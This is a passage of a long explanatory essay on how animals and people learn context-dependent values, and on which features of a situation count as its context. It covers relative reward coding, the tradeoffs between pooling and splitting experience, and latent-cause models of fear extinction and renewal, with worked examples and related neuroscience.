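Here σ_C² measures how unsure the person is about the context's average, and σ_R² measures how much individual rewards vary around it. If rewards vary a lot, a single reward provides little information about the average, so a departure from the average counts for less. This model uses the weighted prediction error as the value itself, although prediction errors are usually used to correct values.

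Suppose σ_C² is 1 and the average is £3.50. In a context that offers only £3 and £4, the variance of the rewards is 0.25, so the factor is 0.8. The £4 then has a value of +0.4 and the £3 a value of −0.4, so a gain of £3 counts as a loss. In a context that offers £2, £3, £4 and £5, the variance is 1.25 and the factor falls to 0.44. The £4 then has a value of +0.22 and the £3 a value of −0.22.

Rigoli and colleagues tested this with 36 people, who chose between a certain sum of money and a gamble on double or nothing. The sums were those in the example. Some people gamble more as the stakes rise and others gamble less. If people see a bigger difference between £3 and £4 in the narrow context, both tendencies should be stronger there. The results supported this, with a correlation of 0.45 between a person's overall tendency and how much it strengthened in the narrow context. But the test is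 indirect, because it assumes people's willingness to gamble depends on how valuable the sum seems to them.

A second experiment, with 32 people, showed that more than one context can matter at once. The computer drew cards worth different amounts from decks with an average of £5, £7 or £9. The £7 deck sometimes alternated with the £5 deck and sometimes with the £9 deck. People's gambling depended both on the current deck's average and on whether the other deck in use had a higher or lower average. Rigoli and colleagues suggest that the appeal of a dish may similarly depend on both the restaurant and the neighbourhood.

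The model applies to contexts that earlier rewards or a cue have already established, so it does not directly cover symbols that appear side by side. But it would explain the starlings' preference, because the average wait was 7.5 seconds in one context and 15 seconds in the other, which made a 10-second wait worse than expected in the first and better than expected in the second.

### When relative values are useful

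Neurons can fire only so fast, which limits how many levels of value they can distinguish. Suppose a brain can tell only ten levels apart. It cannot distinguish 1 point from 3 if it spreads those levels evenly from 0 to 100 points, but it can do so easily if it spreads them from 1 to 3. Relative coding, which fits the levels to the options on offer, therefore makes it easier to learn which option is better when the differences are small.

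Experiments give some support to the idea that an outcome's value depends on the alternatives. In Bavard's data, people chose the better symbol 71 percent of the time in pairs that gave up to 10 points, and 67 percent in pairs that gave up to 1 point, so a tenfold difference in points had little effect. Hayes and Touchard found that people who relied more on relative value learned their pairs better. The same people made more mistakes later, when they had to choose between the worse symbol of a high-value pair and the better symbol of a low-value one.

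Whether relative coding helps a learner depends on the choices it will face. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that foraging animals usually meet prey one at a time and rarely have to choose between two items from different contexts. A bird that has found an insect mostly needs to know whether the insect is good compared with what else is around. There may have been little selection against errors that appear only when an experimenter offers items from different contexts together.

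People seem to adjust, to some extent, whether they learn absolute values or values relative to the alternatives. In *Training diversity promotes absolute-value-guided choice*, Solomyak, Sharp and Eldar (2022) had 27 people learn about images over ten days, in some sessions three at a time and in others six. A person who learns absolute values should choose equally well between images she has seen together and images she has not. With three images at a time, people were 7 percentage points less accurate on pairs they had not seen together. With six, there was no significant difference.

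Learning about six images at once was harder, and people's accuracy during learning was 87 percent instead of 91. Comparing an image with several others made people rely more on absolute value only when they made those comparisons in the same session. Solomyak and colleagues suggest that people who learn about many options together expect to face new combinations of them, which makes absolute values more useful.

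Their data also suggest that repetition does not fully explain people's choices. After accounting for how often each person had chosen each image, they found that people were less likely to choose an image if the images they had previously chosen instead of it had paid well. This effect was weaker when people had learned about six images at a time.

What people pay attention to also affects how much they rely on relative value. Molinaro and Collins cite an experiment by Hayes and Wedell in which some people stopped from time to time to rate how they felt about the options, while others estimated how many points the options would pay. Those who estimated points relied less on relative value later. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people also relied less on relative value after they had chosen across contexts. Conversely, in Bavard's data the estimated weight on reaching the goal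 was higher when people saw what both symbols would have paid, and when they learned about one pair at a time. Both conditions make it easier to see which symbol is the better of its pair.

Taking 3 points over 6 is clearly a mistake if points are worth money. The learner makes this mistake by using a score outside the context in which it learned that score, treating V(x, c) as if it were V(x). If it also remembered that the second pair ran from 6 to 10, it could convert its score of 0 back into 6. The starlings' case is more puzzling, because they remembered the waits accurately and still preferred one of two equal waits.

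What counts as a mistake is less obvious with pleasures. Molinaro and Collins give the example of someone who happily orders chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla, then discovers that the cart also has pistachio, which she likes even more. If she really does enjoy chocolate less when she could have had pistachio, then a lower value for chocolate is correct at that cart. The lower value becomes a mistake if it leads her to turn down chocolate at another cart where the only alternative is vanilla.

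## Why the relevant context has to be learned

In most experiments on hunger, salt or competing options, the researchers decided beforehand which part of the situation would matter, then changed that part and little else. Nobody isolates the relevant part for a learner outside the laboratory. A child whose juice tastes bitter one evening has to work out whether the cause is the toothpaste, the cup, the late hour or the carton. There is a general argument that animals and people must learn much of what matters in a situation from experience.

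### The argument

The same thing can have different results in different situations, as when juice tastes different after toothpaste, and sometimes nothing in view shows which situation applies. *Latent representations in hippocampal network model co-evolve with behavioral exploration* describes an agent that crosses a grid to reach a port in the far corner. The port brings a reward if the agent passed a certain spot on the way, and a punishment if it didn't. The agent therefore needs two states for the same place, depending on whether it has passed that spot.

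Learners also aren't told which situation they are in. *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task* describes someone who eventually realises that two campus cafeterias have the same menu because the same caterer runs both. The cafeterias look different, but for choosing lunch they are one situation. The toothpaste case is the reverse, because the kitchen looks the same as it did in the afternoon but the situation is different. *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization* points out that when the senses cannot tell two states apart, a learner has to infer them from rewards and other outcomes.

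*Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* concludes that a wide range of stimuli can serve as context, not just surroundings such as the room or the time of day. These stimuli seem to become context when a pigeon uses them to resolve an ambiguity.

A learner can't practically avoid the problem by treating every combination of features as a separate situation, because each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations. Three features give 8 combinations, ten give 1,024, and twenty, which is fewer than most kitchens have, give 1,048,576. A child who met a new combination every minute of a 16-hour day would need about three years to meet all of them once.

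Evolution can prepare animals to take account of features that mattered in the same way to most of their ancestors. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, summarise the usual view that constant environments favour fixed responses and variable ones favour learning. But toothpaste is too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for its effect on the taste of juice, and other features matter in some towns but not in others. Genes may also be unable to single out an abstract feature such as ownership, even if it has existed for a long time.

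If this argument is right, learners have to find out for themselves which features belong in the context c. The last step is the weakest, because evolution could specify some of those features without specifying all of them.

### The costs of pooling and splitting

A learner can go wrong in two opposite ways. It can pool situations that differ in what matters, or split situations that don't.

Suppose a neighbour's dog is friendly when its owner is home and snaps when he is out, and he is home for half of a child's visits. Petting the dog is worth +1 when he is home and −1 when he is out, and walking past is worth 0. If the child averages over all her visits, she learns a value of 0 for petting, so she is indifferent between petting the dog and walking past, even though petting it is always either good or bad for her. If she distinguishes the two cases, she pets the dog only when the owner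 is home and gets 0.5 per visit on average, compared with 0 if she pets it every time.

Pooling can be even worse when she updates after each visit. Say the owner is home every other day and she uses the temporal-difference rule with a learning rate of 0.5. The value she assigns to the dog soon swings between +1/3 after a good visit and −1/3 after a bad one. Because good and bad visits alternate, she most wants to pet the dog on the days it snaps.

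As with juice, splitting too finely leaves her nothing to generalise from, because she treats a visit on a rainy Tuesday in a red shirt as unlike any other. A simple formula shows how the two costs add up. Her estimate for a situation is the average of the visits she has grouped with it, and its expected squared error is:

error = (true value − true average of the group)² + s²/n

The first term is the error from pooling, and the second is the error from having few experiences. Here n is the number of visits in the group, and s² measures how much visits vary for reasons she can't discover. Suppose s² is 4 and she makes 1,024 visits, spread evenly over the groups.

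| How she groups her visits | Groups | Visits in each | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 1,024 | 1.004 |
| By whether the owner is home | 2 | 512 | 0.008 |
| By the colour of her shirt | 2 | 512 | 1.008 |
| By ten features, including the owner | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |

Splitting her visits by ten features is worse than not splitting them at all, even though one of the ten is the right one. How finely she should split also depends on how much experience she has, so a beginner can be right to ignore a feature that an expert should take into account. With fewer than four visits, she would do better to pool them, because estimates from two tiny groups would be less accurate than an estimate from one small group.

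*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) proves a limit on how badly an agent can do when it moves from the tasks it learned on to different ones. The limit has the same two parts, one for a division of experience that leaves out something important and one for a lack of data. The paper's example is the children's game of "hot and cold" on an endless grid, where the agent learns only whether each step took it closer to the goal. An agent that stored the best move for each position it had visited would have no move to use when it started somewhere new. But the agent needs to distinguish only eight directions of movement, which are the same at any distance from the goal. The proof assumes that the agent already has a way of dividing up its experience, so it explains why a small state space is useful but not how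 to find one.

Splitting also leaves the learner with no value for new things. *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision* gives the example of a child who knows crisp green apples and mushy yellow bananas and then meets an avocado, which is green and mushy. If she has only learned a separate value for each kind of fruit, she has none for the avocado, whereas she can at least guess if she has learned how good green things and mushy things usually are.

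Splitting sometimes does little harm. In the odour task, most rats learned about each odour separately, although they could have applied what they learned about one to another. Simulations indicated that they lost little reward as a result. This makes sense when there are few odours and many trials, because each group still contains plenty of experiences. The argument against splitting is therefore strongest when there are many features and little time.

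### What animals know from birth

Some contexts affect preferences with little or no learning. Rats that lacked sodium for the first time went straight to a lever they associated with salt, so they didn't have to learn that a lack of sodium matters. But animals sometimes have to learn even how the state of their own body affects what they want. Well-fed rats kept working for food until they had eaten it while full.

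Animals also find some connections easier to learn than others. The best-known evidence is a 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling. Domjan (2015) reviews it, along with his own later work, in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Rats licked a spout for sweetened water, and their licks also set off a light and a noise. Garcia and Koelling then made some rats ill and gave others a shock to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided mainly the taste, while the shocked rats avoided mainly the light and noise.

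This crossover rules out two simple explanations. If tastes were just easier to notice, both groups should have avoided the taste. If illness were just a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats should have avoided everything more than the shocked rats did.

But Garcia and Koelling had no control groups, so they could not rule out another explanation. A shock might make rats wary of any light or noise for a while, and illness might make them wary of any new taste, even if the rats had not connected the cue to what followed it. Domjan and Van Miller found that both kinds of wariness exist, but that the wariness after a shock was gone within five minutes and the wariness after illness within six hours.

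Miller and Domjan exposed rats once to either a light or a sweet taste, followed by either shock or illness. The next day, each rat received the shock or illness it had not yet had, so all of these rats had experienced both. Several days later, rats that had experienced the taste before illness or the light before shock almost completely stopped drinking when that cue was presented again. The other two combinations produced no sign of learning.

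Adult rats may have learned from past meals that tastes go with stomach trouble more often than with pain in the feet. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested five-day-old pups. Their eyes and ears had not opened, so the researchers replaced the light with the feel of a cardboard floor. Illness turned the pups against the taste but not the cardboard, and shock did the reverse. One-day-old pups gave similar results. Domjan concludes that the bias probably has a strong genetic basis.

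The bias only partly guides learning, even about illness. One-day-old rat pups learned to avoid a taste only if the injection came immediately after it, whereas adult rats can connect a taste with illness that follows hours later. Other researchers have also taught rats to avoid a taste paired with shock, under very different conditions. Although the effect is famous, Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen studies have used the full design.

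These experiments are about which cues predict harm, whereas a context changes what something else is worth. Still, a bias of this kind would also narrow the search for context. If four of twenty features are tastes, a sick rat that considers only tastes has 16 combinations to search instead of more than a million. But it will be slow to learn when a light does signal bad food.

People also have biases about where to look. *An inductive bias for slowly changing features in human reinforcement learning* examines a tendency to learn more readily about features that change slowly, and notes that such expectations could come from evolution or from earlier experience. Mery and Kawecki object to sorting behaviour into learned and innate, because the two can influence each other's evolution. So the conclusion should be more modest: animals and people learn much of what counts as context, starting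 from innate expectations about where to look.

### How rats and people search for the right feature

Even with a head start, a learner has to find the right feature among many. In *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species*, Bähner, Popov and colleagues (2025) studied how rats do this. A rat faced two levers, each with a lamp and a loudspeaker above it. On each trial, one lamp lit up, one loudspeaker clicked, and the rat had to press a lever. The researchers rewarded it according to one of eight rules, such as pressing on the side with the light, on the side without the click, or on the side it had not chosen last time.

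Four features could matter: the position of the light, the position of the click, the rat's last choice and whether that choice had been rewarded. Together they make 16 situations. Performance typically jumped within a single trial, whereas a rat that learned the best action in each situation separately should have improved gradually.

The rats seemed to be trying out simple rules one at a time. A typical rat followed one rule for about 14 trials before changing to another, and tried seven of the eight rules. When a rat took up a rule about the light or the click, it began to turn its head towards whichever one the rule was about. Rats did the same when the rewards were random and no rule was better than another. A model in which rats attended to one feature at a time, both when choosing and when learning, predicted the choices of all 29 rats in the comparison better than models that learned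 about every combination of features.

Bähner and colleagues also gave a version of the task to 31 people, who each tried five or six of the rules. They learned 58 percent of them and needed fewer trials than the rats.

This is direct evidence that the relevant context can be learned. The levers, lamps and loudspeakers stayed the same while the feature that mattered changed, and the rats could find it each time. What they tried first depended on what had been rewarded before. Rats that had often alternated between levers under earlier rules were quicker to learn a rule that rewarded alternating. But rats that kept alternating after the rule changed to avoiding the click were slower to learn the new rule. Experience of one environment thus gives a learner expectations about the next, and those expectations may be wrong.

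Trying one simple rule at a time has limits. Bähner and colleagues could not match about a third of the trials to any rule, and they found no sign that rats tried more complicated ones, such as returning to the light only if it had been rewarded last time. The rats did learn one rule that combined two features, which was to repeat a rewarded choice and switch after an unrewarded one. But no rewarded rule combined the light or the click with anything else, so the experiment doesn't show whether rats could learn such a rule if they had to. Many human preferences depend on combinations of features. A friend's joke can be welcome at a party and unwelcome at a funeral, while a stranger's joke may be unwelcome at both.

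### Learned preferences against hand-written rules

A designer who understands an environment might write down the relevant context so that the learner doesn't have to learn it. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with learning the context in a simulation. An agent lives on a grid of nine squares with a fruit tree and a box of one to three batteries. It starts with six units of energy, and every action uses one. Picking fruit counts as achievement, and a battery restores the agent's energy. The game ends when the energy runs out or the agent asks for help.

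Liu and colleagues first trained a controller that could pursue any mixture of the two goals, achievement and energy, and then stopped changing it. A second network, rewarded only for staying alive, learned which mixture to use in each state. The researchers call the mixture an "emotional preference" but don't claim that the agent feels anything.

They compared this network with two rules they had written by hand. The energy rule gave 90 percent of the weight to energy when the agent had three units or fewer left, and 90 percent to achievement otherwise. The battery rule pursued only energy while any batteries remained, and only achievement once they had gone. There were also agents that used one mixture throughout, and a separate controller trained directly on survival. These are the averages over 200,000 games:

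| Agent | Steps survived | Games ended by asking for help | Fruits picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on survival | 16.00 | 3% | 0.09 |
| Learned mixture | 14.97 | 64% | 1.37 |
| Battery rule | 14.53 | 100% | 1.24 |
| Best fixed mixture (half and half) | 12.88 | 100% | 1.75 |
| Energy rule | 11.81 | 90% | 1.47 |

The most surprising result is that the energy rule did worse than ignoring context altogether, since it resembles hunger and is probably the rule many people would write first. One likely reason is that an agent with three units left cannot reach a battery more than two moves away. An agent can therefore do worse with the wrong feature, or the wrong threshold for it, than with no feature at all.

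The learned mixture did best among the agents that balanced the two goals, but it beat the battery rule by less than half a step. Both agents collected the same number of batteries, about 2.1 per game, so the learned mixture's small lead may come mostly from asking for help less often, since asking ends the game early. The network had also learned something close to the battery rule. In 93 percent of the cases where it put all the weight on achievement, there were no batteries left.

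The simulation is good evidence that the choice of context matters, and that an agent can learn a useful one from a distant goal such as survival. It is weaker evidence that context has to be learned, because an agent did almost as well when its designer happened to pick the right feature. The network also had an easier task than an animal does, because Liu and colleagues had already decided which features might matter. They supplied the agent's position and energy and the locations and contents of the tree and the box, so the network only had to learn how to use this information.

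### Whether the division of possibilities is part of what someone values

The state space is a tool for getting reward, but Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that in people it is also part of what they value. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and kept the rule against mixing meat and dairy. Masha later became an atheist, and her beliefs, feelings and choices are now secular. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?", and she still thinks of days as starting at sunset.

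Aronowitz concludes that some of Masha's religious values survive in the way she divides up her options, and so rejects the more obvious description, that she values a secular life and has some old habits of thought. The question Masha asks affects what she eats, since "spicy or not?" might have led her to a different meal, and it comes from something she once cared about deeply.

One reply is that a state space only serves reward. Aronowitz sets out this view with the example of robots in a hedge maze. The designer first decides what a robot is for, then picks the description of the maze, c, that has the highest value:

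value of c = expected reward from the best plan made with c − cost of using c

In a hedge maze, a robot that trims the hedges needs their heights, one that walks through the maze needs a floor plan, and one that clears the paths needs the weights of the obstacles. An observer could guess each robot's purpose from its description of the maze, but the description only reflects that purpose and isn't something the robot values. There is some evidence that people work similarly. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* compares learners that track three binary features, and so have eight states, with learners that drop one feature and have four. As its title indicates, the brain's value signals help determine which features people keep.

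Aronowitz accepts this account of the robots but denies that it fits people. A robot's reward explains its state space, but people's state spaces have many other sources, such as language. French speakers tend to use a new verb when someone changes direction, while German speakers often don't. When volunteers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it at a turn. Old divisions can also outlast the values behind them, because changing them takes effort and would mean reorganising everything already learned. Aronowitz argues that if current rewards neither cause nor predict how someone divides up her options, the division cannot merely reflect those rewards and must itself be a source of value.

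That last step is doubtful, because French speakers presumably don't value turns, even though their way of dividing events is just as independent of reward. Something more must make Masha's division a value when theirs is only a habit. Aronowitz also says she knows of no experiments on whether past values survive in the way people divide up possibilities.

Aronowitz has a better argument in the case of Hamza, who always chooses what is best for birds when he thinks of it. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes, although he knows that the coating on the glass matters more to birds. If he kept overlooking such things, we might start to doubt how much he cares. She cites the philosopher Jeffrey Seidman's idea that caring about someone partly consists in paying attention to what affects them. This is persuasive, but it shows only that failing to draw a distinction can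 count against caring, not that drawing one is enough. If Masha ate a cheeseburger without discomfort and would give up nothing to keep meat and dairy apart, it would be odd to say that she still values the rule.

Aronowitz thinks the disagreement has practical consequences. If Masha's planning is just out of date, she should change it. If she is ambivalent, as Aronowitz believes, she could also resolve the conflict by caring about the rule again. Another character, Zaid, doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of noticing how things affect them. On Aronowitz's view, this gives him a reason, though not a decisive one, to start caring. She admits she isn't sure this is intuitive. Zaid's case can be explained without this claim, however. Once he notices birds, he can find out that he enjoys them, and ordinary learning could then lead him to care about them.

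*Goals and the Structure of Experience* takes a similar middle position, in which goals and ways of representing the world (state spaces) shape each other. A state space can affect which values a person learns without being a value itself. Suppose Masha loves spicy food (+1) and dislikes mild food (−1), and half of her meat dishes and half of her dairy dishes are spicy. If she sorts her lunches into meat and dairy, both categories average 0. She will seem to have no preference about lunch until she starts to distinguish spicy dishes from mild ones.

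## How the brain infers which context it is in

A rat that gets electric shocks after a tone soon fears the tone. If the tone then keeps sounding without a shock, the fear fades, which psychologists call extinction. In 1979 Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles taught rats to fear a cue in one chamber and extinguished the fear in another. The rats stayed fairly calm when they met the cue again in the second chamber, but feared it again in the first. As Gershman, Blei and Niv recount in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010), the fear also came back in an unfamiliar third chamber. Psychologists call this return of an extinguished response in another place renewal.

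*Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021), a review, concludes that extinction depends mostly on new learning and little on erasing the original learning. The new learning affects behaviour mainly in the place where the animal acquired it. If extinction had simply lowered the cue's value, as the temporal-difference rule does, no fear would have been left to return. Extinguished responses can also return without a change of place, sometimes after 48 hours, and animals often relearn an extinguished response much faster than they first learned it.

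Animals therefore seem to keep more than one value for the same cue, and they need some way to tell which one applies. A new chamber is a visible clue, but often there is none. One proposal is that animals infer latent causes, which are hidden contexts that explain why the same cue now has different results. The child whose neighbour's dog is friendly only when its owner is home faces this problem if she can't see whether he is in. She has to guess from other signs, such as his car, and the value of petting the dog is then an average over the possible contexts:

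V(x) = Σ p(c) × V(x, c)

Here p(c) is the probability she gives to context c. If she is 80 percent sure that the owner is home, petting the dog is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Her preference can reverse as soon as she notices that the car is gone, even though she has learned nothing new about the dog.

### How latent-cause models work

Redish, Jensen and colleagues (2007), in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal*, kept temporal-difference learning but let the learner add new states. Their model compares each observation (the place, the cue, the outcome and the time since the last outcome) with a typical example of each existing state. If nothing matches well enough, it creates a new state. A run of worse-than-expected results makes this more likely. When shocks or rewards stop in a new chamber, the model creates a new state and leaves the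 old state's value unchanged.

Gershman, Blei and Niv turned this idea into a problem of statistical inference. They assume that one hidden cause produces everything an animal observes on a trial, and that the animal reasons back from what it observes to the cause. It starts with a prior, which is how likely each cause is before the animal has seen what happens on the trial:

old cause k: Nₖ / (t + α)

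new cause: α / (t + α)

Here t is the number of trials so far and Nₖ is the number the animal has attributed to cause k, so common causes are more likely to recur. The concentration α reflects how readily the animal expects new causes. At α = 0 it attributes every trial to a single cause, and as α grows it comes closer to giving each trial its own cause.

The next step is to find the likelihood, which is how probable the animal's latest observations are under each cause. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the total so the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each cause given the evidence. Finally, the animal learns about the cause it has inferred. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) explains that each cause has its own values, so learning that a light is now harmless under one cause does not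 interfere with its bad value under another. A trial can also belong partly to both causes, for example with a probability of 0.8 for the old cause and 0.2 for the new one.

### A worked example

Suppose a rat has heard a tone in the same room on nine trials, received juice each time, and attributed all nine trials to one cause. If α is 1, the prior on the tenth trial is 9/10 for the old cause and 1/10 for a new one.

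This time no juice comes. Let the probability of an omission be 0.1 under the old cause, which is roughly what nine rewards out of nine would suggest to a rat with no earlier expectations. Under a new cause it is 0.5, because the rat knows nothing about it. The two products are:

old cause: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

new cause: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

The probability of a new cause is therefore 0.05/0.14, or about 0.36, so one missing drop of juice is more likely to be due to chance than to a new situation.

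If the omissions continue, the number of possible explanations grows quickly, because each trial could belong to either cause. A simpler calculation compares only two explanations, that every omission came from the old cause or that every one came from a single new cause. After five omissions, the prior probability that all five came from the old cause is 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 = 9/14. The likelihood of five omissions under that explanation is 0.1⁵, if the old cause keeps its omission probability of 0.1.

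The prior for one new cause is 1/10 × 1/11 × 2/12 × 3/13 × 4/14, or about 1 in 10,000. But under the new cause, juice and omission start out equally likely, and each omission raises the predicted probability of another, so the likelihood is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives about 6.4 in a million for the old cause and 16.6 in a million for the new one, so the probability of the new cause is about 0.72.

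| Omissions in a row | Probability of one new cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.89 |

The probability falls at first because a cause that has occurred only once is unlikely to occur twice in a row, but after that the evidence outweighs the prior.

Fixing the old cause's omission probability at 0.1 makes a new cause look more likely than it should. If the rat attributed the omissions to the old cause, it would also learn that this cause sometimes brings no juice. When I allow for that learning, the probability of a new cause after five omissions is only about 0.07. The rat would treat the tone as less reliable and gradually unlearn the association. This agrees with Gershman and colleagues' simulations, which produced no renewal when everything happened in one place.

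A change of room makes a new cause much more likely. Gershman and colleagues allow for three possible rooms, so after nine trials in the first room, the second room has a probability of 1/12 under the old cause and 1/3 under a new one. A single omission in the second room then raises the probability of a new cause from 0.36 to 0.69. After five omissions, it is about 0.94, even if the model also updates its predictions for the old cause.

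Now suppose the rat has put the nine rewarded trials in the first room down to one cause and five omissions in the second room down to another. When the tone sounds again, the rat uses the room to judge which cause is active, and averages what the causes predict:

| Where the tone sounds | Predicted chance of juice |
|---|---|
| First room | 0.84 |
| Second room | 0.29 |
| A third, unfamiliar room | 0.55 |

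Bouton and Bolles found this pattern with fear. The rat expects juice in the third room because it looks about equally similar to the first and second rooms, and the rat has had more trials in the first.

### Evidence for and against the model

Redish's model starts each new state with a value of zero, so it does not predict that a response will return in an unfamiliar place. It also does not easily explain latent inhibition, the finding that animals are slower to learn what a tone predicts if they have already heard it many times with nothing following it. The delay is smaller if the earlier tones came in a different place, which suggests that animals can assign the two periods to different causes. But Redish's model creates new states mainly when results are worse than expected, and results during the later training are better than expected. In Gershman and colleagues' model, either kind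 of surprise can be evidence of a new cause.

Their model leaves out time, so it cannot explain why an extinguished response returns after 48 hours. Without an added feature, it also cannot explain why extinction takes longer when the cue only sometimes led to the outcome during training. Redish and colleagues could explain the slower extinction because their model tracks the time since the last outcome.

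The theory also predicts how to make extinction last, which is a better test of it. If shocks stop suddenly, an animal should infer a new cause and leave the old fear intact. If shocks gradually become rarer, each trial still resembles the ones before it, so the animal should attribute it to the old cause and lower that cause's value. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013) reports that phasing out the shocks prevented the fear from returning, while ordinary extinction and a schedule that gradually increased the pairing of tone and shock did not. This is fairly good evidence for the theory, although the animals may instead have learned from the gradual schedule that shocks are rare.

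### First impressions of people

People's likes and dislikes show a pattern similar to renewal. Gawronski and colleagues (2010), in *Generalization versus contextualization in automatic evaluation*, studied automatic evaluations, the quick good-or-bad reactions people have without intending to. Earlier research had found these reactions hard to change in some experiments, easy in others, and dependent on context in still others. Gawronski and colleagues propose that which result occurs depends on whether people paid attention to the context when they learned about something.

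People usually pay little attention to the context when they form a first impression, so the impression applies everywhere. Information that contradicts it is surprising and makes them look for an explanation, so they store the new information together with its context. Someone who meets a friendly colleague and later sees him being rude in a meeting may still like him everywhere except in meetings. In four experiments, people's automatic reactions matched the later information in the context where they had learned it, and the first impression in other contexts. When the researchers made the context less noticeable while people learned the contrary information, the effect of context disappeared.

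The worked example gives a similar result if the rat ignores the room during its first nine trials. It then predicts juice with a probability of 0.75 in the first and third rooms and 0.48 in the second. The early experience therefore has more influence than later experience on what the rat expects in a new place, and not only because there was more of it. Similarly, one good argument or one bad experience may change what someone wants in a particular setting and leave the old preference in place everywhere else.

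People could produce these results just by paying attention to the context after a surprise, so the experiments don't show that people infer hidden causes by calculating probabilities. Paying attention after a surprise would still give much of the same benefit with less computation, because people would start distinguishing contexts only once they had a reason to.

### Recognising a context by its features or its outcomes

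In the worked example, the rat uses both the room and the missing juice to decide which cause is active. Passlack and MacAskill (2026) separated these two kinds of evidence in simulations in *Contextual inference through flexible integration of environmental features and behavioural outcomes*. They compare using environmental features to how an experienced baker can tell from the look and feel of the dough that it needs more flour. They compare using outcomes to how a beginner has to bake the loaf, see that it is too wet and add more flour next time.

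Simulated agents ran through a T-shaped maze. A cue near the start showed whether the reward was in the left or right arm, but the agents could no longer see the cue when they had to turn. One kind of agent recognised contexts by their features. It learned which places and cues tend to follow one another in each context, and inferred the context whose predictions best fitted what it was seeing. Another kind recognised contexts by their outcomes. It learned only where the reward was in each context and ignored the cues.

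The agents first trained in blocks of 50 trials. The reward stayed on the same side throughout each block, and the agents could keep trying on each trial until they found it. After training, agents that used features needed one or two attempts to find the reward when it changed sides. Agents that used outcomes needed two or three, because they could detect the change only after finding an arm empty. When the reward's side then varied at random from trial to trial, agents that used features chose the correct side about 80 percent of the time, while agents that used outcomes did no better than chance because the reward's side on one trial didn't predict its side on the next.

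The advantage of using features disappeared when Passlack and MacAskill made the contexts harder to tell apart, either by surrounding the cue with distractors that were the same in both contexts or by moving it further from the turning point. The performance of agents that used features fell towards chance, while agents that used outcomes adapted to changes of side as quickly as before.

Most of the confusion arose the first time the reward changed sides. Because the new context looked very similar to the old one, agents that relied on features kept assuming they were in the old one and added the new cue to what they knew about it. Hundreds of trials later, their descriptions of the two contexts were still muddled. They had pooled two situations that they should have split, which made it harder to recognize that there were two.

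Passlack and MacAskill then let agents average inference from outcomes with inference from features for the first 200 trials, after which the agents used features alone. These agents performed well however many distractors there were. A missing reward is hard to overlook, so agents could use it to detect a new context and then learn what that context looked like. Using outcomes for only the first 100 trials, which included the first change of side, was enough. But agents that kept using outcomes during the random trials fell to chance performance, because the previous outcome was now misleading.

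Combining them may not work this well in general. In a task where agents had to judge whether two successive cues matched, the benefit lasted only about 200 trials after the help ended. Passlack and MacAskill also chose when to end the help, whereas an animal would have to work that out for itself. They suggest that an animal might compare its confidence in each kind of inference, and a preliminary analysis supported this idea.

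The result matters for how preferences form because a learner can use an innate reward both to assign value to a state and to discover that what it had treated as one state is actually two. A child whose juice unexpectedly tastes bitter has a reason to notice the toothpaste, and she can then use it to predict the bitterness before she drinks.

### The hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex

Passlack and MacAskill took their model of feature-based inference from work on the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. They took their model of outcome-based inference from work on the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which helps keep track of rules and results.

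Some neurons in the hippocampus fire when an animal is at a particular place. Many of these also respond to something the animal can't see. In a T-shaped maze, for example, a neuron may fire strongly in the central corridor when the rat is about to turn left and weakly when it is about to turn right. Researchers call these neurons splitter cells. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitter cells represent latent causes, since the corridor is the same in both cases. The paper also cites an experiment by Leutgeb and colleagues, who changed the walls of a box from black to white. The neurons kept their preferred places but changed how strongly they fired, as if the rat thought it was in the same box with new walls. Larger changes in the surroundings can make the neurons switch to different places, which may mean that the animal has inferred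 a new context.

Splitter cells show that the hippocampus has information about the hidden context, but testing whether animals use it requires interfering with the region. Ji and Maren damaged the hippocampus of rats before training, and the rats did not show the usual renewal of fear. Gershman and colleagues reproduced this result in their model by setting α to 0, which leaves the learner unable to infer new causes. Two earlier studies had found normal renewal after other kinds of damage to the hippocampus or its connections, so the region may not always be necessary. According to Nalluru and colleagues, damage matters most when the fear is learned and extinguished in the same place, where it is least clear whether anything has changed.

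Young rats give more specific support. They show no renewal if they both learn and lose a fear before they are about 22 days old. If they learn the fear before that age but lose it afterwards, it returns as it does in adults. The model predicts this pattern if the ability to infer new causes develops at around that age, because the animal only needs to infer a second cause when extinction begins. But the prefrontal cortex is also maturing at this time, so the change may not be due to the hippocampus alone.

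In Passlack and MacAskill's simulations, agents that had learned without help from outcomes had weaker splitter-like activity, especially when the contexts looked alike. In rats, blocking signals from the prefrontal cortex also reduces splitter cell activity. But the experimenters blocked the signals after the rats had learned the task, and the correct turn depended on the previous trial instead of a visible cue. The rats also kept choosing correctly. The simulations suggest how the two regions might work together, but a closer test would block the signals while rats were still learning what a cue meant.

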